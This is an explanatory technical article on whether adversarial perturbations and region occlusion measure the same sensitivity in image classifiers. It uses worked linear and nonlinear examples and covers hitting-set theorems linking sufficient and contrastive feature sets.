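# Do adversarial perturbations and region occlusion measure the same sensitivity in an image classifier?

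## What are the two tests, and what does each report?

Adversarial perturbation and region occlusion are two ways to test an image classifier, a program that labels what a picture shows (for example, "tennis ball"). In adversarial perturbation, a tester computes a very small change to the picture, usually spread over every pixel, that alters the label. In region occlusion, the tester covers one region of the picture, for instance with a grey square, and records how the prediction changes. Researchers call both sensitivity tests and use them to find out what a classifier's decisions depend on. The procedures otherwise have little in common, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

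### Scores, gradients and the size of a change

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The constants in these steps, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. The input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour image, here scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has more than 150,000 of these numbers (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). The output is one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

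The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If "dog" scores 7, "wolf" 4 and "cat" 1, the margin is 3, and the label changes when the margin falls below zero. Occlusion tests commonly report the probability instead, which can change very little even when the margin halves. With only two classes, a margin of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995% and a margin of 5 to 99.3%.

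The input gradient gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which a chosen output changes as that number rises slightly. The output may be a class score, the margin, or the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,000 rates. They hold for very small changes to this particular image and may not accurately predict the effects of larger ones.

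The literature mostly uses two measures of the size of a change to an image. Suppose an image has two pixels, and we raise the first by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.4. The L2 norm of this change is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4, regardless of how many other pixels change. The two norms can differ much more in a real picture. Shifting every number in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9.

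### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) designed an attack that starts with an image x and a wrong label. It searches for the change r with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. No formula solves this for a deep network, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise the sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the balance between them. On AlexNet, an early network for the ImageNet collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, which people can hardly see.

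Their comparison with random noise shows that the effect of a change depends strongly on its direction. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

A much cheaper attack came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

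x′ = x + epsilon · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Epsilon is the most the attacker may change any pixel, which is a limit on the perturbation's L-infinity norm. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves each pixel up or down by epsilon to match. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the same limit would raise it more. With an epsilon of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors got one network to misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images.

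A deep network's loss is not linear, however, so the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes a small signed step, brings any pixel that has changed by more than epsilon back to the limit, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested both single-step FGSM and PGD on a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With an epsilon of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The network and epsilon were the same in both tests, so an attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the model, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. To limit that error, the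 public benchmark *RobustBench* (2020) scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's gradients and some only its outputs.

Other attacks drop the fixed epsilon and look for the smallest change that flips the label, as Szegedy et al. did. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is a fast method of this kind. It replaces each class score with a linear approximation at the current image, then estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the norm of that gap's gradient. It moves the image toward the nearest rival and repeats these steps until the label flips. On GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, the resulting perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, while FGSM perturbations large enough to fool the network on 90% of images averaged 4.7%. Part of that difference comes from the choice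 of norm, since FGSM limits the L-infinity norm rather than L2. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

An adversarial test reports either the success rate at a given epsilon over a set of images or the smallest adversarial distance for a single image. Neither shows which parts of an image the classifier is sensitive to. An FGSM perturbation doesn't show this either, because it changes practically every pixel by the same amount.

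Developers also use the same attacks in adversarial training, where they compute perturbations against the network as it learns and train it on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry's team formulated this as choosing the weights that minimise the largest loss that any perturbation within epsilon can cause. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

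*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The most robust ImageNet model scores 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack at 4/255. No model on the list is newer than 2024. The 30 ImageNet models average 8.5 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of matching architecture. Adversarial training is useful for comparing the two tests because it reliably changes how a model responds to small perturbations, and an experimenter can then see whether the model's response to occlusion changes too.

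### Occlusion, deletion and insertion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network locates the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. They covered one part of the image with a grey square, ran the network, and repeated this with the square in other positions. They then mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. Low values mark the places where covering the image reduced that probability most. A second map shows the most probable label for each position.

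In one of their pictures, of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the label stays "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square but becomes "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball in view. The region that produces the strongest internal activity can differ from the region the output depends on most. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responds to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability falls most when the square covers a wheel.

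The method needs many runs of the network but no gradients. A square of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions inside a 224 by 224 image. Each result also holds only for the region and modification tested, as Abhishek and Kamath stress. The modification includes the fill value, which replaces the hidden pixels. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) note that a lower score may reflect the odd look of the patched image as well as the loss of what was underneath.

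A sliding-patch map is one example of an attribution map, which assigns an importance score to each pixel or region for one prediction. Dozens of other methods produce attribution maps, many of them from gradients, and the maps often disagree. To compare them, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned occlusion into a scoring procedure in *RISE*. For the deletion score, pixels are set to a constant value a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and the network is run after each step until the whole image has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of the original class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map ranks the pixels that matter most first, so the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a larger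 area is better.

On ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, the sliding patch scored 0.1421 for deletion and 0.6618 for insertion. RISE, which averages the network's response over 8,000 random masks, did better on both, scoring 0.1076 and 0.7267. The network is the same in both cases and the scores measure only the quality of the maps, so a low deletion score is not evidence that the network is fragile or robust.

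Deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because the early steps of deletion test the network on inputs close to the image whose label needs explaining. The paper also found that insertion tends to favour spread-out maps and deletion sharp ones, so even two scores based on occlusion can rank methods differently.

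### How the procedures differ

| | Adversarial perturbation | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change per pixel | At most epsilon, often 4/255 or 8/255 | The gap between the pixel and the fill value, up to the full range |
| Number of pixels changed | Usually all | Those in the chosen region; in a deletion curve, a growing share |
| Who chooses the direction | An algorithm, working against this model on this image | The tester, who picks the fill value in advance |
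| What is held fixed | The norm and epsilon, or the label flip when the search is for the smallest distance | The region and the fill value |
| What comes out | A success rate or a smallest distance | A map of changes or a curve with its area |

Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6. Turning a white square of 64 by 64 pixels mid-grey alters only 8% of the image, but the change has an L2 norm of about 55 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5, about thirty times the 4/255 limit. Occlusion is therefore a much larger change under both norms, but it is often less harmful because it isn't optimised to mislead the classifier.

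The two procedures overlap at their extremes. Mądry and his co-authors note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which amounts to occluding the whole image. Conversely, Petsiuk's group warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects. Partly for that reason, they drew their random masks on a coarse 7 by 7 grid and enlarged them smoothly.

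### Sensitivity and reliance

Sensitivity, in the strict sense, is how much the output changes when the input is changed in a specified way. Both tests measure sensitivity, but to different changes. Neither directly observes reliance, which is whether the prediction needs the information in some feature of the image, so researchers infer it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors write that adversarial perturbations help show which features a classifier uses, and Zeiler and Fergus present occlusion as revealing which parts of a scene matter for the classification.

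Either test can lead to a wrong conclusion about which parts of an image a prediction relies on. In a photograph of a sailing boat under an empty sky, adding a faint adversarial pattern to the sky might raise the score for "kite" above the score for "boat", even though the sky had supplied no evidence for "boat". The prediction would be sensitive to that pattern without relying on the sky. If the network can identify the boat from either the hull or the sail alone, covering just one of them does not change the label. A tester who covers one region at a time could then conclude that neither matters, even though the prediction needs at least one of them.

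### Three levels of comparison

Agreement between the tests can mean several things, one of which is that they rank the regions of a single image similarly. Occlusion measures how much the probability or margin drops when each region is covered. For a comparable adversarial measure, a tester can confine the perturbation to one region and record the smallest size that flips the label, known as region-restricted robustness, or can perturb the whole image and see where the perturbation concentrates. The tests agree if the regions whose occlusion causes the largest drops are also those where a small perturbation is enough to flip the label.

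To compare the two tests on attribution maps, an experimenter scores the same set of attribution methods by deletion or insertion and again by a criterion based on adversarial perturbations, then checks whether the two rankings match. A map can do well on both scores even if the two tests give different values for the same regions, because a ranking keeps only the order.

Whole models can be compared by their accuracy under adversarial perturbation and their accuracy on occluded images. The occlusion may be random or adversarial. In adversarial occlusion, the tester searches for the patch position, and usually the patch content, that does the most harm. If models that withstand one test generally withstand the other, the results match at the level of whole models. The tests could still give different results for every region of every image, because a model may improve on both for a general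 reason, such as having learned its classes better.

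## When do the two tests agree in a model simple enough to calculate?

Both tests add a change δ to an image x, where δ lists the change at each pixel, and then run the classifier again on x + δ. δ depends on which pixels may change, by how much, and in what direction. An adversarial attack usually lets every pixel change by up to epsilon and optimises the direction. Occlusion fixes all three in advance and makes a large change in a fixed direction within one region S.

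A tester can also change these settings one or two at a time. Adversarial occlusion keeps the large step but optimises the patch. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) keep the pixel order of the deletion score but replace the black fill with a small FGSM change. Confining an ordinary adversarial perturbation to S changes only the first setting and gives the adversarial quantity most directly comparable with occlusion.

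The models below are small enough to solve by hand. Each computes a single score and labels an image "object" when the score is positive and "no object" when it is negative. For an image labelled "object", the score is the margin. Images are greyscale, and each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

### Region-restricted robustness

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, define the robustness of an image within a region S as

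robustness within S = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ has a different label from x, with δ = 0 at every pixel outside S

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the norm the tester has chosen. If no change inside the region can flip the label, the value is infinite.

Enlarging S cannot raise this number, because every perturbation that fits in the smaller region also fits in the larger one. Large regions therefore tend to look more sensitive than small ones, even when their pixels are no different. Exact values are impractical to compute for modern networks, so Hsieh's team estimated them with PGD, resetting the change outside S to zero at each step and searching for the smallest perturbation size that worked. As with DeepFool, the result is an upper bound. The team used these estimates to score attribution maps.

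One link between the tests follows from the definition and holds in any model. If covering S flips the label, then the covering is a perturbation within S that flips the label, so the robustness within S is at most the size of the change from the original pixels to the fill. This bound is loose, because that change is usually many times larger than a typical epsilon. A perturbation within S may also flip the label when covering S doesn't, because it can change the pixels in a different direction from the fill.

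### A linear score

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, called the bias:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Write w_S for the weights of the pixels in S. Because the score is linear, changing those pixels by δ_S changes it by exactly w_S·δ_S, however large the change. For occlusion this gives

change in score = w_S·(fill_S − x_S)

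With a black fill, the score changes by −w_S·x_S, so it loses the region's contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the importance of a patch as the score of the original image minus the score of the covered one, which is the same change with the sign reversed.

An adversary working inside S wants w_S·δ_S to be as negative as possible. Under an L-infinity limit, the best move is to shift every pixel by epsilon against the sign of its weight. A pixel with weight 0.01 goes down and one with weight −0.01 goes up, and both shifts lower the score by 0.01 · epsilon. The total drop is epsilon times ‖w_S‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights in the region. Under an L2 limit, the best move is to shift each pixel in proportion to its weight, since for two vectors of given lengths the dot product is lowest when they point in opposite directions. A step of length r then lowers the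 score by r‖w_S‖₂, where ‖w_S‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Setting each drop equal to the margin gives the smallest flipping perturbations:

L-infinity: margin / ‖w_S‖₁

L2: margin / ‖w_S‖₂

At exactly these sizes the score reaches zero, and any larger change flips the label. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove both as cases of one formula that also covers other norms. For more than two classes, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculate the distance to each rival class using the difference between its weights and those of the predicted class. The smallest of these distances is the distance to a label change.

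Linear classifiers of real images behave this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. They remark that the pattern FGSM adds looks, to a person, unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The occlusion formula contains the pixel values and the fill. The adversarial formulas don't contain the fill, and the pixel values affect them only through the margin, which is the same for every region of the image. This difference alone can reverse the ranking of two regions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with money instead of pixels. A model predicts future capital as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. A small change to the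 second matters more because its weight is larger. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, setting the first to zero removes $105,000 from the prediction, while setting the second to zero removes only $10,000.

Ancona et al. also say that questions about small changes and about removal have the same answer only when the model is linear. Linearity may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the investment model is linear and the two tests rank its inputs in opposite orders.

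The limiting case of dependence on the fill is a pixel that already equals the fill value. Hsieh and co-authors prove that such a pixel contributes nothing to deletion and insertion scores in general, however much the model depends on it. For example, a black dog can seem not to matter when the fill is black.

The second difference is that positive and negative terms in w_S·(fill_S − x_S) can cancel, whereas the adversarial formulas use absolute values or squares, which cannot. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a two-variable example, f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1). The output is 2 and each variable contributes +1, but raising both by the same amount leaves the output at 2 because the two effects cancel. A uniform fill over a uniform region is a change of this kind, since it shifts every pixel by the same amount.

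The adversarial formulas ignore the limits of the pixel range, but an attacker cannot darken a pixel that is already black. When the required perturbation is large, the adversarial test therefore depends on pixel values too.

### An object on a background

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. An object occupies 1,000 of them, each with value 1 and weight 0.01. The other 9,000 are a grey background, each with value 0.5. Half of the background pixels have weight +0.01 and half have weight −0.01, mixed finely enough that any sizeable patch of background contains about equal numbers of each. The bias is −5.

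The object contributes 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 and the background contributes nothing, so the score is 5 and the label is "object". The table also includes a background patch with as many pixels as the object, to separate the effect of a region's size from the effect of its content.

| | Object | Background | Background patch as large as the object | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
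| Score after blacking out | −5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Smallest L-infinity perturbation | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Smallest L2 perturbation | 15.8 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 5.0 |

Blacking out the object flips the label, while blacking out the entire background does nothing, so only the object matters by the occlusion test. The adversarial test instead shows more sensitivity to the background. A sign attack on the whole image flips the label at an epsilon of 0.05, where each pixel lowers the score by 0.0005. The background has nine-tenths of the pixels, so it supplies 4.5 points of the 5-point drop. An attacker who can change only the background needs an epsilon of 0.056, while one who can change only the object needs 0.5.

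Size explains the factor of nine, but the tests still disagree after correcting for it. The small background patch needs the same perturbation as the object, 0.5, so the two are now equal on the adversarial test. Occlusion still produces a drop of 10 for the object and none for the patch.

Blacking out the small patch lowers each of its 1,000 pixels by 0.5 and leaves the score at 5. The smallest adversarial perturbation of the same patch also changes each pixel by 0.5, but it raises the half with negative weights and lowers the rest, which takes the score to zero. The two changes are the same size in both norms, so the difference in score comes only from their direction.

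A different uniform fill would not have revealed the model's sensitivity to the background. Any constant shifts the positively and negatively weighted pixels equally, so the score stays at 5 for black, white or any grey. Filling the background with random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, typically moves the score by only about 0.27, because the pixels' effects mostly cancel. For the object, the result depends on the fill. Black lowers the score to −5, mid-grey lowers it to exactly zero, and white leaves it at 5 because the object is already white.

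Occlusion does detect the background's influence once an attacker has perturbed the background. A perturbation of slightly over 0.056, applied only to the background, flips the label to "no object" by making the background contribute a little less than −5. Covering the background with any uniform fill returns its contribution to zero and the label to "object". The same occlusion has no effect on the original image, although the two images look almost the same.

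The background, like the empty sky behind the sailing boat, supplied no evidence for the label. But its weights are as large as the object's, so a faint pattern there would change the score.

### What it costs to keep a perturbation small in area

The table also shows that confining the attack to the object, which is a tenth of the image, multiplies the L-infinity size by 10 and the L2 size by about 3.2, the square root of 10. When the weights have equal magnitude, the same relationship holds for any region, because the L-infinity formula divides by a sum that grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the L2 formula divides by one that grows with the square root of that number. Confining a perturbation to 1% of the pixels therefore multiplies the L-infinity size by 100 and the L2 size by 10.

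The factor of 100 can make a flip impossible. If a whole-image attack needs an epsilon of 8/255, the same attack on 1% of the pixels would need to change each one by 3.1, about three times the full range from black to white. An attack limited to that region would then fail, even though its pixels have the same weights as all the others. This is a practical reason not to compare robustness values between regions of very different sizes.

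Godfrey and colleagues tested the scaling on real networks by running PGD on randomly chosen subsets of the input values and recording how often the attack succeeded at each epsilon. For a ResNet50 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the success curves for different subset sizes nearly coincided when epsilon was multiplied by the fraction of the input that could change, or by its square root for L2. Smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits showed the same pattern. The success rate fell noticeably only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input.

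Fawzi and colleagues had found the L2 version seven years earlier in a somewhat different setting. They restricted perturbations to a random subspace, which consists of all combinations of m randomly drawn patterns, each covering the whole image. For a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, they proved that the smallest perturbation in this subspace that changes the predicted class is, with high probability, close to √(d/m) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one. When m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, the same as for 1% of the pixels with equal weights.

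They also proved that the rule holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is only slightly curved. On 1,000 images for each network, they divided the measured distances by the distances the rule predicts. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for all four combinations of network and dataset, for subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. For VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, the ratio was 1.04 at 1% of the dimensions.

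The results agree with the equal-weight calculation, but the classifier could still be more sensitive in some regions than in others of the same size. A random subspace contains about 1% of the squared weights wherever the large weights are, because its patterns spread over all the pixels. For a chosen region, the share depends on the weights inside it. If 1% of the pixels held half of the squared weights, an L2 perturbation confined to them would need to be only 1.4 times as large. If all their weights were zero, no perturbation there would work. Godfrey's subsets were also random, so neither experiment measures how sensitive an object is compared with its surroundings.

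The square-root rule provides a baseline for such a comparison. A region that needs much less than √(d/m) times the whole-image perturbation is more sensitive than its size would predict. In the worked example, the object and background both match the rule exactly, so by the adversarial test neither is more or less sensitive than its size would predict.

### When the score bends

For a small enough step, a network's score is close to linear, with the gradient taking the place of the weights. Occlusion is not a small step. In a smooth model, the score lost by covering a region equals a sum over its pixels:

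(pixel value − fill value) × (average gradient at that pixel along the straight line from the covered image to the original)

A small adversarial perturbation depends on the gradient at the original image, while occlusion depends on the average gradient along a much longer path, from the original image to the occluded one. Ancona and colleagues write occlusion of a single input this way. The version for many inputs follows from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which shows that gradients accumulated along a line between two inputs add up to the difference in output. The gradient and its average are equal in a linear model but can differ by any amount in other models.

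**Saturation.** Let s measure the evidence for the object, and let the score be 10 min(1, s) − 5, so that evidence beyond 1 adds nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same example, apart from scaling, to show where gradients fail. At s = 2 the score is 5 and the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any epsilon. Covering the object reduces s to 0 and the score to −5.

A large enough perturbation can still flip the label when the gradient is zero. Suppose s is 0.002 times the sum of 1,000 white pixels. The label flips when s falls below 0.5, which requires every pixel to drop by 0.75. In the linear model of the previous example, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.5 was enough to reach the boundary, so region-restricted robustness is 50% higher in this model. Occlusion gives identical results for the two models, because blacking out the 1,000 pixels takes the score from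 5 to −5 in both. A gradient attack that starts from the original image finds a flip in the linear model but fails in this one.

**Redundancy.** Suppose two regions, such as the boat's hull and sail, hold evidence s₁ and s₂, and the score is 10 max(s₁, s₂) − 5. With s₁ = s₂ = 1, the score is 5. Covering either region alone leaves it at 5, and covering both lowers it to −5.

Region-restricted robustness, like occlusion, wrongly indicates that neither region matters. An attacker confined to one region cannot bring the score below 5 while the other is intact, so the robustness value is infinite for both regions. An attacker who can change both succeeds by halving the evidence in each.

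*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a related failure in a small two-input network that combines saturation with redundancy. The output stops growing once the inputs sum to 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either input to 0 does not change the output.

Occlusion gives this result because it compares the full image only with the full image minus one region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* relates this to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a feature's effect over different sets of other features already present. In the redundant model, adding the first region to an empty image raises the score by 10, but adding it when the second is already there leaves the score unchanged. The Shapley value of each region is the average of these two effects, which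 is 5.

A slight imbalance between redundant regions hinders some attacks more than others. If s₁ is 1.01 and s₂ is 1, the entire gradient lies in the first region, so FGSM changes only that region and never flips the label. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it lowers s₁ until s₂ is larger, then changes the second region, and eventually flips the label. A gradient map of the original image would mark only the first region as important, although covering that region lowers the score by just 0.1.

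The two tests disagree in the opposite case, where the model needs both regions. Take the score 10 min(s₁, s₂) − 5 with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3. Covering either region drops the score from 5 to −5, so occlusion rates them as equally important. But an attacker can reach the boundary by lowering s₁ by only 0.5, compared with 2.5 for s₂. Sundararajan's group discuss the same minimum function. Their method, integrated gradients, assigns the whole output to the smaller input, while a Shapley-type method divides it equally, and they consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

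How much this matters in practice depends on how nonlinear real networks are over the distance that occlusion covers. The close match to the square-root rule is evidence of near-linearity, but only over short distances. In Fawzi's smallest subspaces, the perturbations were about ten times the smallest adversarial distance. Based on DeepFool's average for GoogLeNet, that would be only about 2% of an image's norm.

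Over longer distances, Ancona and colleagues found clear departures from linearity. They proved that the effects of removing inputs one at a time add up to the effect of removing them together, for every set of inputs, only if the model behaves linearly. They then measured how well the sum of single-pixel effects predicted the joint effect for random sets of up to about 80% of the pixels. The correlation fell as the sets grew in networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a very shallow text classifier, where each word contributed almost independently of the rest, the correlation stayed near its maximum for almost every set size. Changing only the patch size could also change an occlusion map. In their ImageNet example, the map emphasized the main subject only when the patches were larger.

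### The conditions for agreement

With a linear score and the L-infinity norm, the two tests rank regions identically if every pixel in those regions differs from its fill value by the same amount c, and is brighter than the fill where its weight is positive and darker where its weight is negative. Covering a region S is then a sign attack of size c, which lowers the score by c‖w_S‖₁. The smallest flipping perturbation within S has size margin / ‖w_S‖₁. The product of the drop and this size is c times the margin, which is the same for every region, so a region with a larger drop has a smaller flipping perturbation.

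The object in the worked example satisfies the condition. The background doesn't, because a uniform fill changes half of its pixels in the direction of their weights' signs and the other half in the opposite direction.

Even then, the tests rank the regions in the same order but agree on which ones flip the label only if epsilon equals c. When c is 0.5 and epsilon is 8/255, occlusion is a sign attack 16 times as strong, and it will flip the label in many regions where the small perturbation fails.

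Under the L2 norm, the two tests rank regions the same way if each pixel's difference from the fill is proportional to its weight. A simple template classifier meets this condition when its weights are one template image minus another, the input equals the first template, and the fill is the second. The difference between input and fill is then the weight vector itself, so covering a region S lowers the score by ‖w_S‖₂², which ranks regions in the same order as ‖w_S‖₂.

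The two conditions coincide only when all the weights have the same magnitude. Otherwise, even two adversarial tests may disagree if they use different norms. For example, in an image with a margin of 6, one region might have four pixels with weight 1 each, and another might have a single pixel with weight 3. The smallest perturbations that remove the margin have L-infinity sizes of 1.5 and 2, so the first region is more sensitive by that measure. The second is more sensitive under the L2 norm, where the sizes are 3 and 2. (Pixel values here would need a wider range than 0 to 1.) A claim that occlusion agrees with adversarial sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless the norm is specified.

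For a nonlinear score, the gradient within each region must also stay nearly constant, both from the original image to the covered one and over the adversarial perturbation. The linear argument then applies with the gradient in place of w. A tester can partly check the gradient requirement by multiplying the gradient at the original image by the change that occlusion makes, summing over the region, and comparing the result with the measured change in score. In the saturated model, the predicted change is 0 and the measured change is −10. With a mismatch like that, the two tests are no longer guaranteed to agree, although their rankings may still match.

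## What has been proved about the link between the two?

The conditions under which the two measures agree for a linear score rarely hold in a real network. Some results from mathematical logic apply to any classifier, but they address only whether changing a given set of pixels can flip the label, not how far the score moves.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Take one image and its label, and call each pixel or region a feature. A sufficient set is a set of features that guarantees the label whatever values all the other features take. A contrastive set is a set of features that can flip the label when they change and everything else stays the same. Both must be minimal, meaning that removing any member would destroy the property. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, write the two properties, before the minimality requirement, in a form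 close to this:

S guarantees the label of x: every image that matches x on S has the same label as x

R can flip the label of x: some image that matches x everywhere outside R has a different label

A contrastive set is minimal if no smaller set within it can flip the label, even if the image has other contrastive sets that are smaller. The same image can therefore have one minimal contrastive set of 3 pixels and another of 300.

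Suppose a classifier outputs "boat" when region A and at least one of regions B and C are visible, and the picture contains all three. The sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, because keeping either pair guarantees the label whatever happens to the remaining region. The contrastive sets are {A} and {B, C}, because removing every region in either set flips the label.

Covering one region at a time finds only A, because B and C are redundant, like the hull and sail earlier. Showing one region and covering the other two finds nothing, because no single region is sufficient. To discover {B, C}, a tester has to cover regions in combination. Three regions have seven combinations, but a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion.

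### The hitting-set theorem

For any image, the sufficient sets and the contrastive sets determine each other. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. They derived this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems.

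The proof rests on one observation: a set S guarantees the label if and only if the features outside S cannot flip it.

1. Suppose S guarantees the label but shares no member with some contrastive set R. Then all of R lies outside S and is free to change, so the label can flip after all, which is a contradiction. S must therefore hit every contrastive set.
2. Suppose S hits every contrastive set. If the features outside S could still flip the label, they would contain a minimal set able to do so. That would be a contrastive set that S misses, which is again a contradiction. S therefore guarantees the label.

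The sets that guarantee the label are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive family, so the minimal sets of both kinds are the same. Exchanging the two roles proves the other half. In the boat example, a set that hits both {A} and {B, C} must contain A and at least one of B and C, so the minimal hitting sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

It follows that a feature belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. Marques-Silva (2022) states this result separately in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. If a tester could compute every set of both kinds, they would find the same features overall whether they asked what keeps the label or what can change it. B and C appear in sets of both kinds, although single-region occlusion misses them.

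The first theorem to connect explanations with adversarial examples came a year earlier, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), and covers all images at once. The paper defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixel values that forces a given label in any image containing them, and a counterexample as a minimal set that forces some other label. Every explanation must differ from every counterexample in the value of at least one pixel, because otherwise a single image could contain both and would need two labels. Changing a particular image to match the counterexample closest to it, while leaving all other pixels as they were, gives an adversarial example for that image. This theorem concerns specific pixel values, whereas the 2020 theorem concerns which features of one image may change.

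### When features may move only within epsilon

Neither theorem limits how far a free feature can move, so neither describes an adversarial perturbation with a small epsilon. Huang and Marques-Silva added this limit. They call a set of features sufficient at epsilon if no perturbation of size at most epsilon to the other features flips the label, and contrastive at epsilon if some perturbation of that size to its own features does. The hitting-set theorem still holds for every epsilon and every norm, because its proof does not depend on the range of allowed values.

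The sets themselves can change completely with epsilon. In the boat example, suppose the classifier counts a region as present when its brightness is at least 0.5. Region A has brightness 1, and regions B and C each have brightness 0.6. Epsilon limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

| Epsilon | Regions that can fall below 0.5 | Contrastive sets | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | None | The empty set |
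| 0.2 | B and C | {B, C} | {B} and {C} |
| 0.6 | A, B and C | {A} and {B, C} | {A, B} and {A, C} |

At an epsilon of 0.2, the adversary can flip the label only through B and C, while occluding one region at a time with black finds only A. Both answers are correct, although they share no region. In the first row, no adversarial example exists, so there is no contrastive set, and the sufficient set is empty because nothing has to stay fixed. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) covers this case explicitly.

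A successful whole-image attack proves that changing the pixels it altered can flip the label at that epsilon. For FGSM, those pixels make up nearly the whole image. They must contain a minimal set that can still flip the label, but that set may be large or scattered across the image.

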